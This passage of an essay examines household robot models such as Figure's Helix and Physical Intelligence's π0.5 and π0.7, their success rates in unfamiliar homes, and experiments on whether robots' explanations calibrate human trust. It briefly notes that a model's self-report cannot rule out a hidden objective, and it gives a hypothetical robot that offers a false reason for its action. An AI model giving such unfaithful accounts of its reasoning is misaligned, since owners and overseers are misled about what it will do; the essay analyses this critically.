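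An accident in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road illustrates why outside evidence matters. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) list explanations that such a car might offer, for example that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. This would sound reasonable, but they also note that, according to preliminary findings, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact and determined 1.3 seconds before it that emergency braking was necessary. Emergency braking was not enabled. Dazeley and colleagues conclude that people should be able to verify both a system's explanations and how it generates them.

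In the glasses example, the owner could move the toddler's things out of sight and see whether the robot still chose the top shelf. Researchers with access to the network could look for activity that represents the toddler, remove it and see whether the choice changed. Barez and colleagues recommend the second kind of test, along with checking that a model gives the same explanation when people reword the question.

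| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the system | A possible reason, which people can then test | Whether that reason affected the decision |
| Changing the situation | That something affects the decision | How the system uses it |
| Elton's relatedness score | That the explanation and the decision share information | Whether one depends on the other |
| Reading the network with a probe | That the network contains certain information | Whether the network uses it |
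| Altering the network's activity | That a particular internal state affects the decision | What else affects it |

None of these methods fully explains a decision in a large model. Barez and colleagues consider self-reports weak evidence, useful for suggesting hypotheses and deciding what to investigate first. A self-report cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, and it is least reliable when a misleading answer would serve the model's objective. Methods that aim to understand a network completely would be much harder to fool, but their results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. Automated tools can examine far more of a large network, but they can also repeat the same mistake throughout it.

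Interpretability cannot yet replace self-explanation, but a system's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence without outside checks. The two methods work best together, with the system suggesting a reason and outsiders testing it. An ordinary household could do some of the behavioural tests, but the rest require access to the network.

### The version of thesis 3 that survives

General intelligence does not require faithful explanations of every decision, since people have it without always being able to explain their decisions faithfully. It also does not require the ability to report to others, since a person who can no longer speak or write may still think and, as Lindsey notes, presumably still introspect.

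A weaker claim holds. A system that carries out long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings will make mistakes, and to notice them and go back to the step that went wrong, it must keep and use some record of what it has done and concluded. People do this when they add up a column of figures a second time, and language models do it when they reread an intermediate result.

Even this is not strictly necessary. The imaginary robot that looks up every action in an enormous table has no reasoning to check, yet it would count as a general agent under Richens and colleagues' definition. But nobody could build such a table for a real home, so the weaker claim is very plausible for practical systems. The record need not be in words, and a system can use it without being able to explain it to anyone. Faithful reports are useful because they help people correct a robot and decide when to rely on it, which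 applies just as much to a robot that is not generally intelligent.

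## How household robots work today and how often they succeed

Some household robots can now tidy a living room or make a bed in a home they have never entered, though they are not generally intelligent. They learn these chores largely by imitation. People steer a robot by remote control or record themselves doing the work, and engineers train a neural network to produce similar movements in similar situations. Nobody gives the network an explanation of why glasses break or floors get wet, so these robots are a useful test of how much a machine can do without such explanations.

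### From camera images to movements

The Californian company Figure makes humanoid robots. Figure's *Helix* describes the vision-language-action model that the company built to control a robot's upper body. Suppose the owner says "put the cup in the drawer". Helix then works in a cycle:

1. The robot takes a camera image and reads the positions of its own wrists and fingers.
2. A large network combines these with the instruction and condenses whatever matters for the task into a list of numbers. This network has 7 billion adjustable values. It started out as a model trained on images and text from the internet, so it had information about cups and drawers before it ever controlled a robot. It produces a new list seven to nine times a second.
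3. A much smaller network, with 80 million values, receives the latest list along with fresh images and positions. It issues target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.
4. The motors move towards these targets, the cameras record the result, and the cycle continues.

The small network issues more than 20 commands for each list it receives. If the cup shifts, the small network can correct the movement without waiting for the large network to interpret the scene again.

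To train Helix, Figure recorded about 500 hours of robots doing tasks under human control. It used another AI model to write an instruction matching each recorded action. Figure then adjusted Helix's two networks together to reduce the difference between Helix's movements and the operators'. Helix combines what its large network learned from the internet with what the operators demonstrated. When someone asked for "the desert item", for example, the robot picked up a toy cactus.

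Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that also controls the legs. A third network, with only 10 million values, adjusts the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. It learned in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The robot also has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams.

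### What kind of model Helix contains

Helix is trained only to produce the movement an operator would make, given the images and the instruction. No part of it predicts what the kitchen will look like after a movement, so it does not compare two ways of carrying a glass by their likely results. Its closest equivalent to a forecast is an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which helps the robot recognise when to stop.

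Helix may still contain an implicit model. A network that shapes a robot's fingers before they reach a cup probably has some information about how cups behave when gripped. Researchers could look for this information with probes, as they did in the Othello network. Helix is far from general enough for the 2025 theorem to settle whether it contains such a model.

The large network may also have learned causal facts from the internet, such as that worn seals leak. But these can affect the robot's movements only through the list of numbers, and training on 500 hours of object-handling demonstrations would do little to put them there. Helix has no output in words, so it cannot give an owner an explanation.

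Another Californian company, Physical Intelligence, makes models that do produce words. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, split the robot's decision in two:

P(movements, subtask | images, task) = P(movements | images, subtask) × P(subtask | images, task).

If the task is to put the dishes in the sink, the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then chooses movements from the images, the robot's position and the subtask, without using the original task again. The subtask is therefore an accurate record of an instruction the model used, whereas most chatbots' explanations come with no such guarantee of accuracy. But it describes only what the robot will attempt next, and doesn't explain why the robot picks up the plate before the cup.

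### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on a wheeled, two-armed robot in three real homes that had not contributed any training data. The robot put dishes in a sink, laundry in a basket and other items in a drawer. Each task took about two to five minutes, and the researchers averaged the scores from ten trials per task in each home. They report consistent success, but their score is roughly the share of steps completed. Putting half the dishes in the sink counts as about 50%, so a robot could score well without ever finishing a task.

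They also varied the number of places in the training data, from 3 to 104, and tested the robots in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more places. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Training in many kitchens can apparently make up for not having trained in a particular one. Data from other sources was also essential. The roughly 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing chores in homes made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included data from other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

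*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes how the company's 2026 model handled harder instructions. In four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, it had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, for instance to tidy things away or clean up a spill. The paper reports a high success rate, well above that of π0.5. The robot also did tasks it had not been trained on, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, while a person coached it one step at a time. Ai and colleagues could then train the model on the coach's instructions so that the robot could do the whole task alone.

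Figure has published the clearest numbers. Its founder announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a new model, Helix 2.5, without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The Korean summary *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) copies the results from Figure's chart. Figure counted a trial as a success only if it met the full criterion, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

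| Chore | Criterion | Success without human-behaviour data | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
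| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the model without human data, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.)

Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance, meaning that the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places, and used that version unchanged in all 30 homes.

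The human-behaviour data comes from a collection called Index. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week, together adding about 35 minutes of activity every second. That is as much as 2,100 people recording day and night would produce. The two models in the table had the same design and the same training on the three chores, so the human data very probably explains the difference between them.

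### How reliable 56% is

A whole-task score is strict because a chore has many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the chore. If the robot's chance of success were the same for each toy and independent of the others, a 40% chance of putting away all 14 toys would mean about a 94% chance with each. Under the same assumptions, the model without human data would have about an 81% chance with each toy, and raising that to 94% would make it about eight times as likely to put away all 14.

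The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel. The robot completed the towel task more often than the toy task, but it was probably worse at handling a towel than a toy.

A video of a robot completing a long task does not show how often it succeeds. Figure filmed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row without human help. A robot that succeeded at each action 99% of the time would complete all 61 in about 54% of attempts. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took.

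Competitors criticised the Helix 2.5 results almost immediately, according to 新浪科技's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the failures. Sunday's own model had folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%), each with a single garment. At that rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. That is far better than Figure's 62%, but Figure's robot also had to put the towels in a basket and work in unfamiliar homes.

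All of these results come from Figure and Physical Intelligence, which chose the chores, ran the trials and judged the outcomes themselves. The Chinese report's author thought Figure's 30 homes still looked like well-lit show homes. A house with a toddler, a dog and unwashed dishes might be considerably harder for a robot.

### Robots that plan with a learned model

Other robots use a model to predict the results of their actions before they act. One such model is V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025. It predicts abstract features of a scene, as LeCun recommends, and learned to do so from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict how those features change after each movement.

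To move a cup, the arm receives a picture of the cup in its new place. The planner considers many possible series of movements, predicts the features that each would lead to, and picks the series for which

distance(predicted features, features of the goal picture)

is smallest. The arm carries out the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan. This is a predictive model in the full sense.

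In tests at two laboratories, a robot arm that planned its movements picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, an imitation-trained model. For a box, the rates were 65% and 10%. But the arm took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, time in which Helix issues 3,200 commands, and people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages. The results do not show that a planner would make beds more reliably than Helix 2.5, because the tests involved only one arm at a table and newer imitation-trained models are much better than Octo.

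π0.7 combines the two approaches. It has a separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues call a world model. Given the current camera views and a subtask such as "open the fridge door", the generator produces pictures of how the scene should look a little later. The main network then finds movements that lead from the present view to those pictures. The generator makes new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds at most.

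These pictures show a desired result and do not forecast what a particular movement will cause. If a shelf is loose, the generator may still produce a picture of a glass standing safely on it, and π0.7 has no step that predicts what will happen when the robot lets go of the glass. In January 2026, the company 1X announced a similar method for its humanoid robot, NEO. A model generates a video of NEO carrying out an instruction, and another network works out the movements that would produce that video.

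Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 with and without the generated pictures. They report that the pictures help it follow instructions and cope with new situations, partly because words like "open the fridge door" do not specify how to grip the handle. However, π0.7 can work without the pictures, and Helix 2.5 works without a picture generator. This is evidence that an explicit predictive model helps a household robot, but current robots do not need one for simple chores.

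### NEO and its remote operators

1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first American deliveries for 2026. The company did not claim that NEO could already do all the housework by itself. For a chore that NEO has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely, looking through its cameras. Recordings of the session can then help train NEO to do the chore alone.

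When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch, a remote operator controlled everything it did. Fetching a bottle of water from the fridge took more than a minute, and putting three things in a dishwasher took five minutes.

An owner who comes home to a loaded dishwasher cannot tell whether a neural network or a remote operator controlled the robot, so the finished chore is poor evidence of what the robot can do by itself. To judge how far to trust the robot's own abilities, the owner needs to know which chores it did without help and how often it tried them and failed.

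### Why the robots still fail

One explanation for the failures is that the robots do not understand what they are doing. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots at another company, argued that Figure's numbers prove that imitation does not generalise, because a system that generalises should work in a new place every time. This standard is too high, since people also fail at familiar jobs in unfamiliar kitchens. A rise from 8% to 56% in homes the robot had never seen is clearly some generalisation.

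The Chinese report gives a better version of the criticism. It suggests that a vision-language-action model in an unfamiliar situation may repeat a failed movement because it cannot work out why the movement failed, much as the Sphex wasp keeps checking its nest. This probably happens sometimes, but Helix 2.5 also recovered from many mistakes. When it was badly placed to grasp something, it stepped back and changed its stance, and it sometimes walked round to the other side of the bed. The robot could do this by reacting to what its cameras showed, as Brooks's robots did in 1991, without an explanation of what had gone wrong.

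These chores are also a poor test of thesis 2, since a robot can put toys in a basket without working out why they were on the floor. An explanatory model would matter more if the same toy kept falling out through a hole in the basket.

Figure favours the view that robots have too little data. Its earlier *Project Go-Big* trained Helix to walk through cluttered homes using only video people recorded from their own point of view, with no robot demonstrations. For Helix 2.5, the company compared four models trained on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. Each doubling improved the model's predictions of the robot's next movement. Figure used the smaller models to forecast the largest model's error, and was off by only 0.54% of the total change.

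This is good evidence that more data will further improve those predictions, but much weaker evidence about housework, because the measure was the error in predicting movements, not the share of chores completed. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data. The improvement therefore came from a broad range of human activity and not mainly from examples of those chores, which is encouraging for Figure's plan.

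The kind of data may matter as much as the amount, as it did for the taxi network that saw only the best routes. π0.7 avoids a similar problem by also learning from failed attempts, with labels for quality, speed and mistakes. At test time, Ai and colleagues ask it for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes. Versions without these labels, or without recordings of earlier models at work, did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. More data can therefore help produce better models of the world, since a robot that has seen what happens when a grasp fails has a better chance of learning the effects of its actions.

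In "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity" (2025), Brooks attributes robots' difficulties to hands and touch. He argues that companies are training robots on video of people, although much of human skill depends on what people feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a person with numbed fingertips struggles to light a match. Brooks adds that neural networks became good at speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and prepare that data, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

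Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), by contrast, calls generalisation a bigger challenge than dexterity. The results from the 30 homes partly support this, because the robot succeeded 8% of the time in one case and 56% in another with the same hands. The robot completed 237 chores with those hands, but they may still account for many of the 183 failures. Folding towels also depends less on touch than washing a wine glass does.

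Having a person operate a robot remotely can help show whether it fails for lack of understanding or because of its body and controls. The operator understands what a dishwasher is for and why a wet glass slips, but has to work through the robot's cameras and hands. If the operator fails where the robot fails, better explanatory models would probably not help much. NEO's five minutes for three dishes suggest that its body or controls seriously limit it, whatever the state of its software. Ai and colleagues made a similar comparison by having π0.7 fold a shirt with a pair of arms for which they had no laundry data. It did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms. The operators' far better understanding of shirts gave them no clear advantage in that test, although they might have improved with practice.

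## Whether a robot's explanations make people trust it rightly

Figure's robot was better at making beds than at tidying toys, and it often failed at both. The owner of such a robot has to decide which chores to leave to it and which to supervise. According to thesis 4, nobody has good grounds for leaving a chore to a robot that lacks explanatory models or cannot explain itself. Psychologists have studied what makes people trust robots, and a few experiments have tested whether explanations help.

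### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or a machine, although some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for machines. Viehoff (2023) discusses this dispute in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the robot carry the glasses. Either can occur without the other. An owner may trust the robot with the dishwasher but load it by hand because that is quicker, while someone with a broken wrist may rely on a robot they do not trust.

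Suppose a robot almost never drops a mug but drops one wine glass in five. An owner who has watched it carry mugs for a month lets it carry the wine glasses too. This is *overtrust*, trust that exceeds what the robot can do. A neighbour who once saw it drop a wine glass now carries every mug himself. This is *distrust*, which Lee and See define as trust that falls short of what the robot can do. Both people trust the robot equally with mugs and wine glasses, when they should trust it more with mugs. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call *functional specificity*.

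Both errors have caused problems outside the home. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automatic navigation failed. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See think trust matters most when a machine is too complex for people to understand completely. A household robot is that complex, so its explanations have to be useful to people who will never know how most of it works.

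### Marcus and Davis on Rosie the robot

A well-known argument for thesis 4 comes from Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019) and a newspaper article from the same year, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. It has roughly five premises:

1. AI systems that only detect statistical patterns do not grasp time, space or causality.
2. A machine that does not grasp these lacks most of common sense. It can recognise a cheese grater, but it cannot work out what the holes and sharp edges are for.
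3. The real world is open-ended, unlike a board game, so a household robot will keep meeting situations that nobody prepared it for.
4. In some of those situations, a machine without common sense will fail badly. It cannot even follow a general rule against harming people, because it has no concept of harm.
5. People should not trust a machine in their home if it is liable to fail in this way.

Marcus and Davis conclude that we cannot trust a robot like Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, unless she understands the basics of how the world works.

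The argument is about whether the robot deserves trust, and it does not require Rosie to explain anything to the family. In an interview in The Economist, *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus says that the main problem with current AI is that it isn't trustworthy enough, and that validation is the key to making it so. He calls the search for explainable AI a "bandage", useful mainly for finding out why imperfect software goes wrong.

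The first two premises described the AI of 2019 better than they describe today's. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, Marcus recounts asking a language model of the time how much water is left after a bottle breaks and all the water comes out. One of its answers was two hundred gallons. The best models now get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions right, although they too learned largely from patterns in data. A robot may still use little of what its language model has learned to control its movements, so the premises could be true of the robot even if false of the model.

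The fourth premise is a matter of degree. According to the book excerpt in The Economist, machines with common sense are "far more likely to be reliable" than those that rely on statistics alone. This is plausible, but it does not show that common sense is necessary for every job. A robot that only folds towels can do little damage, whatever it fails to understand. The argument is much stronger for a robot that is free to move around the house, because nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong.

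Marcus and Davis don't think common sense would be enough. According to InfoQ's *Book Review Rebooting AI*, they also call for good engineering, human values and regulation.

### The case for robots that explain their actions

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, make a different argument, about communication. If someone asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry, the person may want to know what it is doing, how it will make the drink cold, and why it isn't going to the fridge. The robot could answer that it is fetching a drink from the pantry, that it will add ice, and that the person's younger brother drank the cold one this morning. Sakai and Nagai think people will distrust a robot that cannot answer such questions and may stop using it.

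Without an answer, the person cannot tell whether the robot has a sensible plan or has confused the pantry with the fridge, so some distrust would be reasonable. But the person could wait and see whether a cold drink arrives, which is a good test when a mistake does little harm. Explanations matter more when waiting to see the result would be unsafe, for example when a robot picks up the wrong bottle of medicine.

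Sakai and Nagai also warn that a robot could explain all its actions correctly and still not seem more reliable, because no one could take in all the details. It has to estimate what the person already expects and explain the difference. This is close to Halpern and Pearl's point that a good explanation depends on what the hearer knows.

Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) argue in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* that deep learning alone leaves the reasons for a robot's behaviour inaccessible, so a robot also needs a system that reasons about causes. It could then share its explanations with people and learn from their replies. For example, if the robot tells its owner that the dishwasher caused a puddle, and the owner points out that the dog has just knocked over its water bowl, the robot can correct its model. If the owner is right, this would make the robot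 more trustworthy as well as easier to understand.

Marfil and colleagues describe the goal as gaining people's trust. Whether explanations do this is a question for experiments, and the results are mixed.

### What makes people trust robots

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) combined the results of earlier studies, ten of which reported correlations between trust and another factor. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

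| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms | 0.34 |
| All characteristics of the robot, including performance | 0.24 |
| Environment, such as the task and the team | 0.11 |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 |

The last two correlations were too uncertain to rule out zero. Performance correlated most strongly with trust, which is encouraging because trust should depend on performance. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. There were also few studies, and they dated from 1996 to 2010, before robots could do much housework. Hancock and colleagues did not include explanations among their search terms, so their results do not show how explanations compare with performance.

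A more recent meta-analysis by McKenna and colleagues focuses on the vulnerability of the person who trusts, which they say researchers have often overlooked. This is a serious gap because Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability. Someone who rates an imaginary robot on a questionnaire has nothing to lose if the rating is wrong.

Paul Robinette and colleagues came closer to making people really vulnerable in "Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios" (2016). A robot guided people to a room in an office building, and did it badly for half of them. A few minutes later the researchers staged a fire, and the robot offered to guide people out. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

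The experiment measured reliance more directly than trust. Some people may have doubted the robot but followed it because they were frightened, or because they assumed the building's owners would not use a dangerous one. The experiment still shows that people can ignore strong evidence about a robot's performance when they have to decide quickly. People relied on the robot without an explanation from it, so a lack of explanations does not always prevent overtrust.

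### Three experiments on explanations

In "A tale of two explanations", Mark Edmonds and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles by recording people doing it. The robot combined a model of the forces involved with a grammar, a set of rules for which actions can follow which. The researchers then showed people different explanations of what the robot was doing. Detailed displays of its internal decisions as it worked raised trust more than a written summary did. But the explanations that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening bottles. So people may base their trust on whatever is easiest to follow, even if the robot's success depends mainly on something else.

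Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether explanations make a robot seem more competent. In an online study, 92 people watched short clips of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses, and bet on which would win. Both robots chose their moves with the same program. In two of the three groups, one robot gave reasons, for example that it had blocked its opponent from winning part of the board, while the other only announced its moves. In the third, neither gave reasons.

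People found the explaining robot more human-like and lively, but not more intelligent or competent. In the two groups where one robot gave reasons, that robot received 90 of the 183 bets, just under half. In the group without explanations, 57 of 93 bets went to the red robot, although it played no better than the blue one. Ambsdorf and colleagues suggest that its colour, voice, seat or particular moves may have led people to prefer it.

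They were surprised that explanations did not make a robot seem more competent. But this result is good for calibration, because the robots played equally well and preferring the one that gave reasons would have been a mistake.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared long and short explanations. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and a BDI agent chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. Winikoff gives the example of an agent that fetches its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Asked why, it could give six reasons:

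- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- It has a card of its own.
- A colleague's card is also available.
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, is out.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

A *contrastive* explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent used its own card instead of borrowing one. The only relevant reasons are then that it has a card and prefers to use it.

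Winikoff tested such explanations on people recruited online, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some read full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. After removing careless or inconsistent answers, Winikoff had 104 participants. The table gives their median trust on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
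| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 to 3.2 | 3.0 to 3.2 |

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Participants who trusted technology in general also gave both systems higher trust ratings.

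### More trust and better trust

Winikoff describes the two systems as trustworthy, so people in this study were probably right to trust them more. That would not be true of a robot that makes mistakes. Suppose a robot reports on 100 evenings that the kitchen floor is dry, and it is right on 80 of them. The table compares three imaginary owners of this robot.

| What the owner hears | Correct reports believed | Wrong reports believed |
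|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| An explanation that is equally convincing on every evening | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| An explanation that reveals most of the doubtful cases | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 |

Both explanations make the owner believe more of the correct reports. The convincing explanation also makes the owner believe eight more of the wrong reports, so somebody may slip. The revealing explanation might include the fact that the robot last checked the floor before the dishwasher started, which gives the owner a reason to check it again.

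An experiment in which the robot is always right cannot distinguish these two explanations, because both lead to the same high trust. To measure calibration, researchers have to include cases where the robot is wrong and check whether people trust it less in them.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues did this for AI advice, though not for robots, in "Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" (2021). People solved problems with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its advice whether the advice was right or wrong, as in the second row of the table. Winikoff cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations instead made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. That doesn't improve calibration if people reject good recommendations as readily as bad ones.

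Explanations can therefore raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. None of these experiments shows that a robot's explanations help people match their trust to its reliability. This is only weak evidence that they can't, because most of the experiments were not designed to test this. The experiments also involved brief encounters, whereas an owner who lives with a robot for a year can compare hundreds of its explanations with what happened.

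### A convincing explanation that is false

In Ambsdorf and colleagues' study, a network chose the robot's moves, and a separate program compared each move with 12 hand-written rules to produce a reason that fitted. When the reason given was that the robot had blocked its opponent, this was true, but the network may have chosen the move for an unrelated reason. A reason produced this way can justify a move well without faithfully explaining why the network chose it.

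An unfaithful explanation does harm when people use it to predict what the robot will do next. Suppose a robot puts glasses on the top shelf because most families do, but says it is keeping them away from the toddler. The glasses are out of the toddler's reach either way. But the owner now believes that the robot takes the toddler into account, and lets it put away the cleaning fluid. The robot puts the fluid under the sink because most families keep it there, and the toddler can reach it.

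The owner could have seen the danger if the robot had given its real reason, and might at least have checked if it had given no reason. So a false explanation can be worse than none, even when the action it explains was correct.

People may be slow to notice such explanations. Sakai and Nagai mention a common belief that robots do not lie and that their knowledge is always correct. They also suggest that seeing a robot try to make itself understood may lead people to agree with it, even if its explanation has a logical gap. This could give a robot's makers an easy way to increase trust without improving the robot.

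In the Jim Rutt interview, Marcus calls a similar weakness the gullibility gap. People see a small sign of intelligence and assume there is much more behind it. Some people believed that Eliza, a chatbot that only matched keywords, was a real psychiatrist. A robot that can talk sensibly about toddlers is far more impressive than Eliza, so its owner is even more tempted to assume that it acts on what it says.

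### How to explain a wet floor

The case for explanations is strongest after a robot fails, because its owner then has to decide what to fix and whether to rely on the robot again. Marfil and colleagues report that Das and colleagues studied robots whose plans fail unexpectedly. Non-experts were best at identifying the failure and its solution when the explanation included the context and the robot's past actions. This finding is more useful than knowing whether the explanations made people feel more trusting.

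Marfil and colleagues also describe a method by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro that compares the robot's failure with the most similar situation in which it would have succeeded. The robot finds that situation using a network of causes and effects that it learned from simulated attempts. Contrasts may also help people decide who is responsible. In a study of self-driving cars that Winikoff cites, contrastive explanations helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss, although they did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary explanations.

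Suppose that the robot mops the kitchen at eight o'clock and reports that the floor is dry. At ten, somebody slips on a puddle. An apology would tell the owner nothing about what to do next. A useful explanation might contain the following:

| Part | What the robot reports | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | It reported a dry floor, but the floor was wet two hours later | See which of the robot's abilities is in doubt |
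| Context and past actions | It mopped at eight, the dishwasher started at half past, and it did not check again | Compare the account with what the family remembers |
| Probable cause | The puddle starts under the dishwasher door, so the seal may be leaking, but nobody has inspected it | Look at the seal |
| Nearest success | If it had mopped after the dishwasher finished, the floor would have been dry at ten | Change the order of the chores |
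| Present limits | Its report is out of date if the dishwasher has run since the last check | Ask for a new check before walking on the floor |

The last part does the most to calibrate the owner's trust. The owner only has to disregard the robot's reports in one kind of situation and can otherwise keep trusting it with floors. The owners of the mugs and wine glasses lacked this functional specificity.

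The robot also has to explain its action against the alternative the person has in mind. If the owner is asking why it did not put out a warning sign, an answer about the order of the chores won't help. In one of Winikoff's situations, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered only why it had not tossed the pancake instead, leaving out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation, probably because tossing had not occurred to them. Winikoff recommends letting people say which alternative they mean.

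The robot does not need an explanatory model for all of this. A simple log can record the failure and the past actions, and a report that gives the time of the last check could have prevented the fall without explaining anything. Finding the probable cause and the nearest success requires knowledge of what makes the floor wet, but a plumber or an owner with the log could provide that knowledge. A robot that could find these itself would save them time, and would be most useful to somebody who lives alone and doesn't know how a dishwasher works.

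## What evidence and rules could justify trust in a robot

Airline passengers trust an aeroplane that explains nothing to them. They rely on the engineers who designed it, the regulators who certified it and a long record of safe flights. A household robot might earn trust in the same way. If testers established that it almost never hurts anyone, its owner would have good reason to rely on it, and thesis 4 would be false.

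But explanations do play a part in airliner safety. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test this by flying for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Instead, engineers analyse how each part can fail and what would happen next, and they test many parts separately. The engineers have a very good explanatory model of the aeroplane, even though the aeroplane has none of itself. Nobody has a comparable model of a neural network that turns camera images into movements, so the makers of household robots have to rely much more on counting failures.

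### How many trials it takes

A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and performs 99% of them as intended will still make 100 mistakes, as Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means*. Most of these will be harmless, like dropping a towel. Serious failures, like spilling hot oil on someone, have to be very rare, which makes them hard to measure.

Suppose a tester wants to show that serious failures happen in fewer than one movement in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of n movements without a serious failure would be

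(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

If each movement independently has a one-in-a-million chance of serious failure, the chance of seeing no serious failures in 3 million movements is about 5%. A tester who sees none in that many movements can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. For any small rate, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate. If one serious failure happens during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 million movements to reach the same conclusion.

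At 10,000 movements a day, one robot would make 3 million movements in 300 days, and 100 robots would make them in three days. But one serious failure per million movements is not very safe, because a robot that makes 3.65 million movements a year could still have three or four serious failures every year. To show that it has fewer than one in a century, testers would need about 1.1 billion movements, or 110 days of work by 1,000 robots.

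Published tests are far smaller. Most research studies report only 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). After 40 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Even if none of the 420 chores in Figure's 30-home test involved a dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about one in 140 chores.

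### Why a good record may not carry over

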